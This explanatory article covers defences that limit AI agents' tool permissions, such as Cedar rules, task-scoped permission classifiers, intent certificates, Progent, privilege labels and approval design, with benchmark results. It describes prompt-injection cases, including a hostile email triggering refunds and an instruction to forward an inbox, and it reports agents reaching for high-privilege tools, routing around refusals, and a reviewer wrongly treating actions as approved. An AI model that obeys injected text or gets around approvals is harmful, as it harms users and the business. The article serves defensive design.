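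| Conflict | One rule permits Gold refunds under $100, and another forbids Gold refunds under $500 | Gold customers get no refunds |

People make these mistakes too, so the checks are just as useful for rules written by hand. The checks can't detect a rule that is logically sound but wrong. If the translation set the clerks' limit at €500 instead of €50, they would miss the error because the rule would be neither impossible nor always true. AWS accepts that validation can't confirm what the author meant, and its tool returns each rule beside the original sentence so that a person can compare them. AWS also says that feeding errors back to the model makes translations significantly more accurate, but it publishes no figures with that statement.

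A rule's original wording needs as much care as its translation. "No more than three refunds per hour" could mean three for each clerk or three for each customer. "Recently" has to become a number of minutes, and "after a refund" leaves open whether a failed refund counts. A person writing the rule by hand has to settle these questions, but a model may settle them without anyone noticing.

History conditions lose part of this protection because, as InfoQ reports, Cedar's analysis tools can't handle them. Amazon gives this as its reason for making Dogwood a separate language. The shop's approval rule is the only one these tools can't check, and it is also the most complicated. It makes sense to keep such rules few and use plain Cedar for everything else.

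A newer Amazon service, Greenlight, drafts rules from a company's procedures and logs of the agent's past calls. Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026) describes the preview version, which flags conflicts and shows which recorded calls a proposed rule would have blocked. Greenlight also searches for combinations of tool calls that would break a rule. Finding none proves only that the agent stays within the rules and system the company described, according to Computertrends' *AWS Greenlight staví matematické zábrany kolem agentů s umělou inteligencí*. Basing permissions on logs is risky because they may include calls the agent should never have made.

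The shop has few enough rules to write them by hand, and AWS also considers this approach reasonable for a small set. Translation is more useful to a company like the mortgage-audit firm LoanLogics, an early Greenlight user whose agents have to follow thousands of lenders' policies.

### The shop's rules

The table sets out the decision for each operation and request source. "Ask" means that the call fails until the manager has approved it.

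| Operation | Customer, web chat | Clerk, staff console | Manager, staff console | Nightly job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `search_help` | Allow | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| `read_order` | Own orders only | Allow | Allow | Late orders on its list |
| `read_customer_record` | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| `send_email` to the customer concerned | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Allow |
| `send_email` to anyone else | Refuse | Ask | Ask | Refuse |
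| `issue_refund`, total up to €50 | Refuse | Allow | Allow | Refuse |
| `issue_refund`, total over €50 and up to €500 | Refuse | Ask | Allow | Refuse |
| `issue_refund`, total over €500 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| `run_sql` | Refuse | Refuse | Ask | Refuse |

The customer concerned is the one whose case is open or, for the nightly job, the one whose order it has just checked. Web chat visitors who haven't signed in get only `search_help`. When the manager's own request needs approval, the host shows the manager the exact email or database command to confirm. The manager doesn't have to confirm a €120 refund, because the €500 limit caps the loss on each order, while one database command could affect every customer.

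Most refusals need no rule, because the default is to refuse. The exception is the €500 limit, which the shop writes as a prohibition so that no permission can override it.

Six requests show how the rules work together. None of the orders has had an earlier refund, and the manager is working in a new conversation, so no clerk's lower limit applies.

| Request | Matching permission | Matching prohibition | Decision |
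|---|---|---|---|
| A clerk asks for a €40 refund | Clerks, up to €50 | None | Allow |
| A clerk asks for a €120 refund | None until the manager approves | None | Refuse, then allow if the manager approves |
| The manager asks for a €120 refund | Manager, up to €2,000 | None | Allow |
| A customer asks for a €20 refund | None | None | Refuse |
| The manager asks for a €600 refund | Manager, up to €2,000 | Any refund total over €500 | Refuse |
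| A customer asks to see someone else's order | None | None | Refuse |

The customer's €20 refund is the smallest in the table, but customers can't authorize any refund under the rules. A clerk can still request it after looking at the order. The manager has to pay the €600 refund without the assistant. If the shop had already refunded €20 on the first clerk's order, the total refund would be €60 and the clerk would need the manager's approval.

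## Narrowing the tools to the task

While the assistant is summarizing a clerk's inbox, a hostile email could prompt it to issue a €40 refund, which the shop's rules would still allow. The host can refuse this call only by checking it against the clerk's request.

One way to narrow the tools is to work out which permissions a request needs before the agent starts, and withhold the rest. The assistant needs no tools to summarize emails already in its context. If the host removes all six tools, the hostile email can't cause a refund, however persuasive it is.

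### Reducing access but never adding to it

A component outside the agent reads the request and lists the permissions it expects the task to need. This component can be a set of rules, a trained classifier or a language model. It has to finish before the agent reads any emails, web pages or tool results, because an attacker may have written some of that text. In *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), for example, a coding agent's system predicts a limit for the whole task before text from the code repository is available.

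The host then applies the intersection rule, allowing only the calls that both this list and the fixed policy permit. The component can therefore remove permissions but can't add any. This matters because the component interprets ordinary language and will sometimes be wrong. If it decides that a web chat customer's request needs `issue_refund`, the fixed policy still blocks the refund. At worst, a mistake leaves the requester with as much access as the fixed policy already gave.

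The component can err by over-granting or under-granting. Over-granting leaves the agent with a permission the task doesn't need, which an attacker could exploit or the model could use by mistake. Under-granting withholds a permission the task needs, which causes a false denial. Any test has to measure both errors, because a component that withholds every permission never over-grants.

### Noyan's test on 600 company tasks

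Noyan's design combines the task classifier and the ban on certain pairs of permissions with a role limit, which caps the permissions an agent working for a given department may hold. An agent gets a permission only if all three layers allow it. When an engineer asks the agent to summarize a page on the company's internal wiki, the classifier should keep the agent's permission to read the wiki and remove the other twelve permissions in its role.

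Noyan tested the design in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026). The 15 permissions fall into three risk tiers. The four riskiest each have a weight of 3, the next eight 2 and the last three 1, so an agent that holds all of them has a weighted exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

The classifier was fine-tuned from RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is very small by current standards. Noyan trained it on 500 of the 600 synthetic tasks and tested it on the other 100. Training took about fourteen minutes on one graphics processor. The table compares each arrangement with an agent that always has all 15 permissions.

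| Layers in use | Weighted exposure removed |
|---|---|
| Role limit | 27.9% |
| Task classifier | 84.2% |
| Role limit and task classifier | 84.4% |
| Role limit, task classifier and combination ban | 84.4% |

The classifier accounted for nearly all of the reduction. With the classifier alone, an agent kept permissions with an average weight of 4.89 out of 31, of which only 0.53 was unnecessary. This comparison slightly overstates the benefit, because few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions. The role limit alone is a more realistic baseline, and adding the classifier to it still removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

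However, this measure also rises when permissions that tasks needed are removed. The role limit's extra 0.2 percentage points came entirely from two tasks in which it blocked something necessary. The classifier withheld at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks, and the role limit raised this to 23%. Before the experiments, Noyan had set targets of under 10% for this rate and at least 0.90 for precision, which is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the permission types. No setting met both targets.

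The settings are confidence thresholds. For each permission, the classifier produces a score between 0 and 1, and the system grants the permission if the score is high enough. Riskier permissions need a higher score. Noyan ran the same thresholds on Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model that received instructions and six examples but no special training. Two of the six settings show the trade-off:

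| Thresholds (high, medium, low risk) | RoBERTa: tasks with every needed permission | RoBERTa: average unnecessary weight | Haiku: tasks with every needed permission | Haiku: average unnecessary weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 (recommended) | 79% | 0.53 | 86% | 0.91 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 | 84% | 0.97 | 90% | 2.88 |

Lowering the thresholds gave RoBERTa's users five more complete tasks per hundred but nearly doubled unnecessary access. It gave Haiku's users four more per hundred but tripled unnecessary access. Choosing between the models involves the same trade-off, since Haiku withheld less but granted more unnecessary access.

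Noyan argues that a better classifier wouldn't help much, because some permissions are too broad. Permission to read the database covers both harmless and sensitive queries, and it accounted for 34% of the unnecessary weight. In one variation, a fixed list of approved recipients replaced the classifier's decision about external email. This raised precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and cut under-granting from 21% to 18%. The remaining under-granting was spread across twelve permissions, so no other single fix would have brought it below 10%.

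The combination ban had no effect because the classifier never granted a banned pair. If the classifier fails and the agent falls back on its role limit, the ban reduces the weighted permissions of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%. But it also blocks 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. For instance, an analyst's agent loses web access even when its task involves no file, because its role includes reading uploaded files. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 didn't use both halves of the banned pair. Noyan therefore suggests applying the ban only when an agent tries to use both, but hasn't tested this.

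All 600 tasks are legitimate requests, so the results show how much access the classifier removes in ordinary use, not how well it withstands an attacker. The training and test tasks also come from the same six departments. The classifier might misclassify requests from a new department, and the shop would need examples of its own requests.

### Intent certificates

Noyan's classifier selects which tools an agent gets but does not limit how the agent uses them. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents*, add limits on the tool arguments. Their system turns each request into an intent certificate, a short-lived record of the actions the request justifies, the data it covers and the largest effect it allows.

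Suppose an organisation lets an agent read records and export them in bulk, because it needs each ability for some tasks. A user asks, "Show me this period's records and summarize any anomalies." The certificate lists reading and summarizing, restricts both to the current period, and rules out exports and changes. The system hides the export tool from the model. If the model calls the tool anyway, perhaps following an instruction in a document, the system refuses the call because the user's request didn't justify an export.

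The limits also apply to how permitted tools are used. If a user asks for a new entry of 23.50, a call to create an entry of 2,350 fails. At the shop, a certificate for "Refund €40 on order 4127" would specify the order and the amount, so a €50 refund on another order would fail even though the clerk is allowed to issue it.

Zhu and Wang distinguish two guarantees. If every call passes through the system, it never allows more than the fixed policy allows, however bad the certificate is. The guarantee that the agent stays within the user's request is weaker, because it also requires an accurate certificate and a correct estimate of what each call will do.

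They measured the gap in 306 trials, in which three open-weight models each attempted 34 synthetic tasks three times. Of these trials, 198 involved an attack or an ambiguous request, and the other 108 were ordinary tasks. The models wrote both the certificates and the tool calls. The certificates were added as a layer on top of OpenPort, an existing gateway that can save a proposed change as a draft for a person to review.

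No unsafe action took effect, but in 40 of the 198 attack or ambiguous trials, the system accepted a draft that went beyond the user's request. Zhu and Wang call this "unsafe accepted authority", because a hurried reviewer could still approve the draft. The rate was 9% for Llama-3.3-70B, 24% for GPT-OSS-120B and 27% for Qwen3-Next-80B. In 24 cases, the draft contained a larger amount than the user had requested. In the other 16, a deceptive tool had led the model to write a draft that looked like a routine new entry.

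The system completed no unsafe actions, but this is less impressive because it didn't fully complete any of the 108 ordinary tasks either. It produced a reviewable draft for 36 of them and failed on 67 because the model wrote a malformed call. The rest ended in a question or an unknown action. In a separate test with 176 scripted tasks, OpenPort completed no unsafe actions even without certificates. The use of drafts is therefore probably much of the reason no unsafe actions were completed, and the certificates' own contribution is the number of unsafe drafts they prevented.

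The models were much better at identifying what kind of action a user wanted than the limits of that action. Depending on the model, they identified the kind of action correctly in 73% to 85% of cases, but the exact data it covered in only 18% to 58%. Zhu and Wang also rescored the recorded trials with stricter checks on those limits. The stricter checks eliminated the unsafe drafts but also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that reached a draft from 33% to 14%.

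Another of their experiments shows why hiding tools isn't enough. Across 54 attack tasks, removing unneeded tools from the list reduced unsafe proposals from 50% to 44% for GPT-OSS-120B and from 93% to 70% for Qwen3-Next-80B. The models could still misuse the tools that remained. When the system also checked each call's arguments, it accepted none of the unsafe proposals.

The shop can avoid part of the accuracy problem by not using a model to supply details the host already has. The host tracks which case the clerk has open, and that case identifies the customer and the order. A model only needs to determine whether the clerk wants a summary, a reply or a refund.

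### Conseca and MiniScope

A language model can also write a complete set of rules for each request. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) describes Conseca, a Google prototype that does this. The model receives the user's request and context the developer trusts, such as file names and colleagues' addresses, but never the contents of emails. Ordinary code then checks each of the agent's actions against the rules.

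In one example, Alice asks the agent to find unread work emails and answer any that are urgent. The rules let the agent send email only as Alice, only to work addresses and only with "urgent" in the subject line. They forbid deleting email, because the task doesn't require it. Each rule comes with a short reason that a person can check.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks. The agent completed an average of 14.0 tasks with no rules, 12.0 with Conseca, 12.2 under a fixed policy that forbade only deletion, and none under one that forbade all changes. They also planted an email that told the agent to forward messages about security vulnerabilities. Without Conseca, the agent forwarded them even when the user had only asked it to sort emails into categories. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails. The trial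 was small and used an older model, but it fairly demonstrates that whether an action is right can depend on the user's request.

Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025) designed *MiniScope* to avoid both handwritten policies and reliance on a language model for security. It takes the agent's proposed plan and finds the minimal set of permissions that covers it. To do this, it uses the way broad OAuth scopes include narrower ones, and then an optimization method, integer programming.

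*Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that more than one choice of tools may count as "the least access", which the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss. Suppose a shop clerk needs a customer's address. `read_order` would return it, and so might `read_customer_record`. Neither tool's data includes all of the other's, so which tool gives less access depends on which data the shop considers more sensitive, and whoever sets the costs decides that.

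### Vague requests

All these methods work best when the request describes the job. A request like "Sort out the complaint about order 4127" leaves unclear whether the clerk wants a reply, a refund or just an explanation, and the assistant may have to look at the order to determine which is appropriate.

Noyan gives a similar example from engineering. An agent investigating a fault may at first need only to read the fault report. It then needs to read the source code the report points to, and finally to run the code to reproduce the fault. A classifier that is given only the opening request must either withhold the later permissions, which breaks the task, or grant them all at the start, which gives the agent nearly every permission its role allows. Noyan argues that even such open-ended tasks allow some narrowing, since an agent looking for a fault rarely needs to post messages in the company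 chat.

Making the component stricter or more lenient doesn't solve this. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that, on a benchmark called AuthBench, leading models can withhold access a task needs while granting access it doesn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes from that research that a single setting between cautious and permissive can't correct both errors at once.

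Zhu and Wang instead base what the agent may do on the system's confidence about what the user wants. When confidence is low, the system asks the user to clarify. When it is moderate, the agent may prepare a draft. The agent may act immediately only if the request is clear and low-risk. The system also divides requests that have several steps. For "find duplicate records, show them to me, and delete the one I approve", the first certificate covers only finding and showing the records. After the user chooses a record, the system issues a second certificate for deleting that record alone.

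For the complaint about order 4127, the host could start with read-only tools and let the assistant propose the next step. The clerk's answer would then be a new, much clearer request.

### Poisoned task descriptions

An attacker can also manipulate a component that reads language, a weakness that Noyan accepts in the classifier. If an attacker can add "and refund the sender" to the text the classifier reads, it will classify the task as needing a refund. The attacker could then obtain any access up to the role limit, except the banned combinations. Surapani and colleagues raise the same concern about systems that derive permissions from natural language, since a manipulated prompt may include requests for more than the user intended.

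The main defence is to control what the component reads. Zhu and Wang take the certificate only from the authenticated user's own message. Attachments, web pages, tool results and the agent's earlier answers can inform the work but can't justify new permissions. Conseca follows the same principle but lets developers widen the trusted context. More context makes the rules more precise, but it also gives attackers more places to insert instructions. Tsai and Bagdasarian note that even an email address is long enough to contain one.

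At the shop, the host has to pass the clerk's typed words to the component and leave out the emails. If clerks paste emails into the message box, the host can't separate them from the clerk's own words, so the staff console should let clerks attach an email to a request as a separate item.

Web chat customers can phrase their own requests to justify every tool, but they gain nothing by it because the fixed policy still applies.

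Some legitimate requests ask the agent to follow instructions in outside text. Tsai and Bagdasarian give the example "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The component can't determine which permissions this needs without reading the email, but reading it lets the email's author influence that decision. The clerk who wants to refund every order that arrived broken has a version of this problem.

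### Choosing a plan that needs less access

The permissions a task needs often depend on how the agent goes about it. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a way to test whether a coding agent needs a permission by running the task with all requested permissions, then again from the same starting point without that one. Sometimes the agent meets a refusal, changes its plan and still produces working code, which shows that the task didn't need the permission even though the first plan did.

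Zhou and Zhang illustrate this with an assistant that has to write a report. It could process approved records on the user's own systems, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Either plan might produce a good enough report. Each permission in the second plan may be essential to it, so a tool such as MiniScope could approve them all as the minimum without the user learning that the first plan would disclose less.

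They propose that an agent look for a suitable plan within its existing permissions before it asks for more. Let Π_q(g) be the plans that achieve goal g with at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for a plan that satisfies

π ∈ Π_q(g) and A(π) ⊆ G

If several plans qualify, the agent can compare how much data they expose, what they cost and how much effort they require from the user. If none qualifies, it can ask for a specific extra permission, offer a more modest result or ask what the user would prefer. The comparison won't always show which plan is best. For example, one plan might read more private data on the shop's own systems while another sends less data to an outside company, and the shop has to decide which is worse.

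Suppose the manager asks how many of this week's twelve late orders contain a coffee machine. The assistant could write one database query with `run_sql`, which is high-risk and needs the manager's confirmation. It could also call `read_order` twelve times, which is slower but changes nothing and needs no confirmation.

### Showing the model what access costs

An agent can favor the second plan only if it has information that `run_sql` is riskier. Most systems check permissions when a call arrives and give the model no way to compare its options beforehand. In *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026) propose assigning penalties to access and showing them to the model.

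One proposal gives the example of a coding assistant connected to GitHub. With one common type of token, the assistant can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, in every repository the user can access. To summarize the open issues in one repository, it needs only two read-only tools. In the proposed system, the agent starts with a small set of permissions and can temporarily borrow others from a larger set that its owner has approved. A fixed limit always rules out dangerous combinations, including the combination of all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two.

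Borrowed permissions use up a budget for as long as the agent holds them. The cost per minute is

ρ = s × Σ (h × w)

where the sum covers every borrowed permission. The weight w is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administrative control. The factor h starts at 1 and rises if the agent keeps making requests. The multiplier s depends on how many of the Rule of Two's properties the session has already acquired: it is 1 for none, 1.5 for one and 3 for two.

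Suppose the assistant has to repair a faulty build in a public repository. It reads public issues, which strangers can write, so the session already has one property. Permission to read the code costs 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Permission to write adds a second property, because the assistant can then change something outside the conversation, so both permissions together cost 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. Borrowing both for 20 minutes would cost 240 units. In the paper's illustration, the assistant reads for six minutes to find the fault, borrows permission to write for six more, and then returns both. This costs 93 units, including a small surcharge for the second request, and shortens the time in which an attacker could misuse the write permission.

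The prices only guide the model. A separate program issues the credentials and enforces the budget and the ceiling, so those limits hold even if the model ignores the prices, as long as the agent can't reach the data another way. Parkinson and colleagues acknowledge that the weights are arbitrary and that prices could reveal to an attacker which data is sensitive. The repair is simulated, with numbers chosen to show how the system works. It doesn't show that a real model would choose the lower-priced plan, and a model has no natural reason to save its budget.

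### What privilege labels change

Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues tested part of this idea by adding privilege labels to tool descriptions. Each label gave the tool's class (read, write or administer) and a cost from 1 to 10. The costs did not count against any budget, and the models were free to ignore them.

To check whether longer descriptions alone explained the drop in over-privileged runs, the researchers replaced the labels with equally long notes about response times. The notes didn't help any of the eight models, so the content of the labels mattered. They also raised DeepSeek-v3.2's rate of over-privileged runs from 18.6% to 30.7%.

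Labels alone often only delayed the use of a high-privilege tool. In one scenario, Qwen3.5-397B had to publish an article. Without labels, it tried one ordinary tool, got a temporary error and switched to a high-privilege tool. With labels, it tried all three ordinary tools, got three errors and then used the same high-privilege tool. When it also had an instruction to prefer the least privilege and retry first, it called the first ordinary tool again, and the call worked.

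The share of scenarios that each model completed without any high-privilege tool shows the same pattern:

| Model | Neither | Labels | Instruction | Labels and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 3.9% | 5.7% | 18.8% | 30.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5.5% | 14.2% | 19.9% | 30.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.8% | 21.5% | 39.5% | 51.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 50.9% | 52.4% | 68.9% | 65.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 11.9% | 14.7% | 30.0% | 20.0% |

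Labels alone made little difference for most models. The instruction helped all five. Adding labels to it helped three of them further, but GPT-5.2 and Claude, which were already cautious, did better with the instruction alone. This suggests that prices alone won't produce the careful planning in the GitHub example. A model also needs a reason to economize and advice on what to do when a cheap tool fails.

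Labels don't have to be exact. On two smaller models, most of the benefit remained when the researchers replaced 30% of the label values with random numbers. But a model can follow a wrong label, so the shop should write its own labels, based on the grades it has already assigned. In the main experiment, every label correctly separated ordinary tools from high-privilege ones, which real labels may not do.

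### Narrowing at the shop

The clerks' requests fall into a few types, so the staff console can offer a menu of tasks, and the host can look up the tools for each one. The shop doesn't need to train a classifier, and an email can't change what the clerk picked. Only a request that fits none of the options has to go to a language model, which chooses the nearest type or asks the clerk.

| Clerk's request | Tools the host leaves | Limits for this task |
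|---|---|---|
| Summarize this morning's emails | None | The emails are already in the context |
| Where is order 4127? | `read_order` | Order 4127 |
| Tell this customer about the delay | `read_order`, `send_email` | The open case and its customer |
| Refund €40 on order 4127 | `read_order`, `issue_refund` | Order 4127, one refund of €40 |
| Sort out this complaint | `read_order`, `read_customer_record` | The open case, until the clerk chooses a next step |
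| Refund every order that arrived broken | `read_order`, `issue_refund` | Orders from this morning's emails, within the clerk's usual limits |

The host applies these limits on top of the fixed rules. Narrowing adds less for the nightly job, which always does the same task, and for web chat customers, who already have only two tools.

The narrower set of tools in the first row stops the attack that the rules allowed. The task in the last row is the hardest to protect. If a stranger falsely writes that a parcel arrived broken, the refund still matches the clerk's request, falls within the clerk's permissions and uses only the task's tools, and narrowing those tools further can't show whether the email is true.

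## Changing permissions during a task and asking a person

Permissions set before a task starts can turn out to be too narrow. If a clerk asks where order 4127 is, the host leaves the assistant only `read_order`. But if the parcel has come back damaged, the clerk may want a refund, which needs `issue_refund`.

An attacker wants the same kind of change. If the assistant reads an email that demands a refund on order 5310, it may request `issue_refund` too. Both requests start with text the agent read during the task, and the host can't tell them apart just from the fact that the model requested a tool it doesn't have. Some honest tasks will fail if the host always refuses, but the earlier narrowing achieves little if it always agrees.

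### How Progent changes permissions

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that checks an agent's tool calls against a policy and updates the policy during the task. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool and can limit the arguments. As in Cedar, rules that forbid a call override rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice with the subject "TODOs for the week".

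1. Before the agent reads anything, a language model drafts the first policy from the user's request. The policy allows only a search for emails with that sender and subject.
2. The agent finds the email, which asks for a summary of the user's recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes adding tools for reading emails, looking up Slack details and sending Slack messages. This is an expansion, so it needs approval.
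3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name, and the model proposes allowing Slack messages only to that name. This is a narrowing, so it applies at once.
4. The agent reads the 20 latest emails. One contains an injected instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. If this fools the model into proposing `send_email`, the proposal is another expansion, which the approver can refuse.
5. The agent tries to forward the inbox anyway. Progent blocks the call and returns an error that tells the agent to continue with the user's task. The agent then posts the summary.

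The model that proposes policy updates first decides whether a tool call could require an update, looking only at the user's request and the call. It reads the call's result only if so, which gives hostile text fewer chances to influence the policy.

### Telling a narrowing from an expansion

A language model writes the proposals, but a conventional program classifies them. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, a new policy P′ is a narrowing when

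A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

and an expansion otherwise. Progent uses an SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions on values such as numbers and text can all hold at once. For each tool, the solver looks for a call that the new policy would allow and the old one would refuse.

Suppose the shop's policy allows refunds of up to €50 on order 4127. Lowering the limit to €40 is a narrowing, because it allows no new calls. Raising it to €60 is an expansion, because a €55 refund would now go through. Replacing the rule with one that allows refunds of up to €10 on order 5310 is also an expansion, even though the limit is lower, because the old policy allowed no refunds on that order.

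Cedar's analysis tool makes a similar comparison when someone edits the shop's rules. Progent makes it repeatedly during a task, which guarantees that the set of allowed calls can shrink but not grow between approvals. Shi and colleagues call this monotonic confinement, and it holds even if an attacker completely controls what the policy-writing model proposes.

The guarantee doesn't cover the first policy, which may already be too broad, or attacks that use only allowed calls. For example, if the assistant may email the customer whose case is open, hostile text could still change the content of the email. Progent also doesn't check the agent's written answers, so it wouldn't stop the web chat agent from repeating private information in a reply.

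The solver also can't determine whether an expansion is legitimate. Alice's to-do list and the injected instruction both lead to expansions, and the approver has to tell them apart.

### Progent's results

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as both the agent and the policy writer. They approved every expansion of permissions automatically to simulate a careless user. On AgentDojo, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another prompt injection benchmark, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent.

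They also compared four ways of handling updates on AgentDojo:

| Setting | Narrowings | Expansions | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates | Never proposed | Never proposed | 2.5% |
| Automatic denial | Applied | Refused | Slightly below 1.0% |
| Automatic approval | Applied | Applied | 1.0% |
| Human review | Applied | A person decides | 0% |

The first policy alone stopped most attacks, because many AgentDojo requests state clearly what the user wants. Automatic approval was safer than no updates, probably because most updates narrowed the agent's permissions. It also let the agent complete more tasks. Automatic denial is the safest setting that needs no person. In the to-do example, however, it would let the agent find Alice's email but not carry out any of the requests in it.

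The 0% for human review depends on the researchers' assumption of an ideal approver, a user with strong security awareness who would review the first policy and reject any malicious recipient.

Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would have had few decisions to make, but the test always allowed common read-only tools, which probably kept that percentage low.

Later tests by other teams gave less favourable results. In *KAIROS*, Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026) compared Progent with their own defence, with no person available to approve anything. They ran the AgentDojo tests in the table below themselves and took the other figures from the benchmarks' publications. AutoDojo is a version of AgentDojo in which a language model rewrites each injection up to six times to get past the defence.

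| Benchmark and agent model | Attack success, no defence | Attack success, Progent | Ordinary tasks completed, no defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% | 11.5% | 82.7% | 78.2% |
| AgentDojo, Qwen3.6-35B | 28.3% | 5.4% | 87.0% | 82.1% |
| AutoDojo, GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% | 66.7% | 63.2% |
| AgentDyn, GPT-4o | 37.8% | 1.7% | 53.3% | 6.7% |

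Two other papers that compared Progent with their own systems got different results. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that Progent had an attack success rate of 3.82% on AgentDojo and completed 60.8% of ordinary tasks. *Bounded Agents* (2026) found no successful attacks when people wrote Progent's policies by hand. The tests used different models, test software and policies, so no single figure describes how well Progent works.

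The AgentDyn result matters most for tasks that change midway, because AgentDyn's tasks are open-ended and the agent finds out what to do as it goes along. Progent blocked nearly all the attacks in these tasks, but it also blocked nearly all of the agent's legitimate work.

The original baseline of 39.9% is also out of date. In a small test with 20 attacks per model, *aiAuthZ* (2026) found that two 2026 models resisted AgentDojo's standard attack without any defence. For one of them, adding a strict list of allowed payments brought no benefit and reduced completed tasks from 100% to 80%. The list blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, which a person could have approved in seconds.

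### Who should approve what

At the shop, a clerk might ask the agent only where an order is. The clerk can then approve adding a €40 refund to the task, because clerks may issue refunds of that size. A €120 refund would still need the manager's approval.

During a task, an agent can regain only permissions that the host removed for that task, so a web chat customer who "approves" a refund does not change the agent's permissions.

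### What the request should show

Under European payment rules, the code that confirms an online payment must be tied to the amount and payee shown on the screen, and it becomes invalid if either changes. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that approvals for an agent's actions need to be tied to the exact action in the same way. The agent must also be unable to produce the approval itself.

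They recommend that a trusted program write the request from the tool call, with any explanation from the agent in a separate box marked as untrusted. They tested this with 15 language models as approvers. The models caught 30% of harmful requests when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read the program's. The models also refused 16% of harmless requests that looked slightly suspicious, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. No people took part, so the test doesn't show how much a clerk or manager would notice.

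An approval request can be accurate but uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging users' files, and 31 involved approval requests that showed a command without its effect. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the script contains. If the assistant asks to use `run_sql`, the description "delete 312 customer records" would help the manager more than the command alone.

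People also want to know whether they can undo an action. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permission requests they get from coding agents. Based on the answers, they recommend telling the user in the request whether and how they can reverse the action.

For the clerk's €120 refund, the manager could see this:

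| What the request shows | Where the host gets it |
|---|---|
| Refund €120 on order 4127 | The tool call |
| Already refunded on this order: €0 | The order system |
| Requested by: the clerk's name, on the staff console | The clerk's sign-in |
| The shop may not be able to recover the money | The shop's own risk grades |
| Unchecked explanation: "The parcel came back damaged" | The assistant |

### How long consent lasts

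*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026), a survey of 21 proposed systems and five commercial agents, reports that some permission systems offer the choices "always", "once" and "never", familiar from phone apps. "Once" is the safest way to say yes, especially if the approval also expires. The approval can still be out of date when the action happens, so the enforcement point has to check whether it still applies.

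Answering "always" to a permission request saves time but can allow far more than the user intended. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the coding agent's command-line version had written a rule letting it run some shell commands without asking. Many of these rules covered every command for a programming language such as Python, which in practice lets the agent run any program it writes.

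Between these extremes, a person can approve a limited group of actions. Kodathala and colleagues recommend that a reusable approval have an expiry time, a maximum number of uses, and fixed values for every argument except those the person deliberately leaves open. For example, after a courier damages a delivery, the manager could approve one refund of up to €120 on each of eight named orders, valid until the end of the day.

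Software shouldn't approve a request just because a person has approved ten similar ones. Salerno and colleagues found that people sometimes click through requests because they are tired or in a hurry. The host could instead suggest a narrow rule based on those approvals, such as allowing emails to one courier, and ask the manager to confirm it as a separate decision.

Automated reviewers can also interpret a user's earlier consent too broadly. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a model that reviews the coding agent's actions in place of a person. In most of the mistakes the developers examined, it detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. In one case, the user had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the reviewer took this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

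### What a refusal means

A refusal can be as ambiguous as an approval. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a practitioner who refused several requests from a coding agent, which then stopped asking and continued another way. The practitioner couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the refusals. Trying another method is fine if the user objected only to the first method, but not if the user objected to the result.

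The shop could give the manager two ways to refuse. "Not this way" would block one call and let the assistant look for an alternative, while "Not at all" would also remove `issue_refund` for the rest of the task. The host can remove the tool immediately because this narrows the assistant's permissions. The host should also block other routes to the same result, such as an email promising the customer a refund.

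Repeated refusals suggest that something is wrong. After three refusals in a row or 20 in one session, Anthropic's automated reviewer stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the run.

### How often people approve

Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, up from 93% in an earlier report. Most requests are probably harmless, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless. The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they do object to some kinds of request.

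Anthropic also ran an experiment to test whether people refuse dangerous requests. It hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. At some point, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command, and 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the request came early in a session, compared with about 5% when it came after 50 or more other requests.

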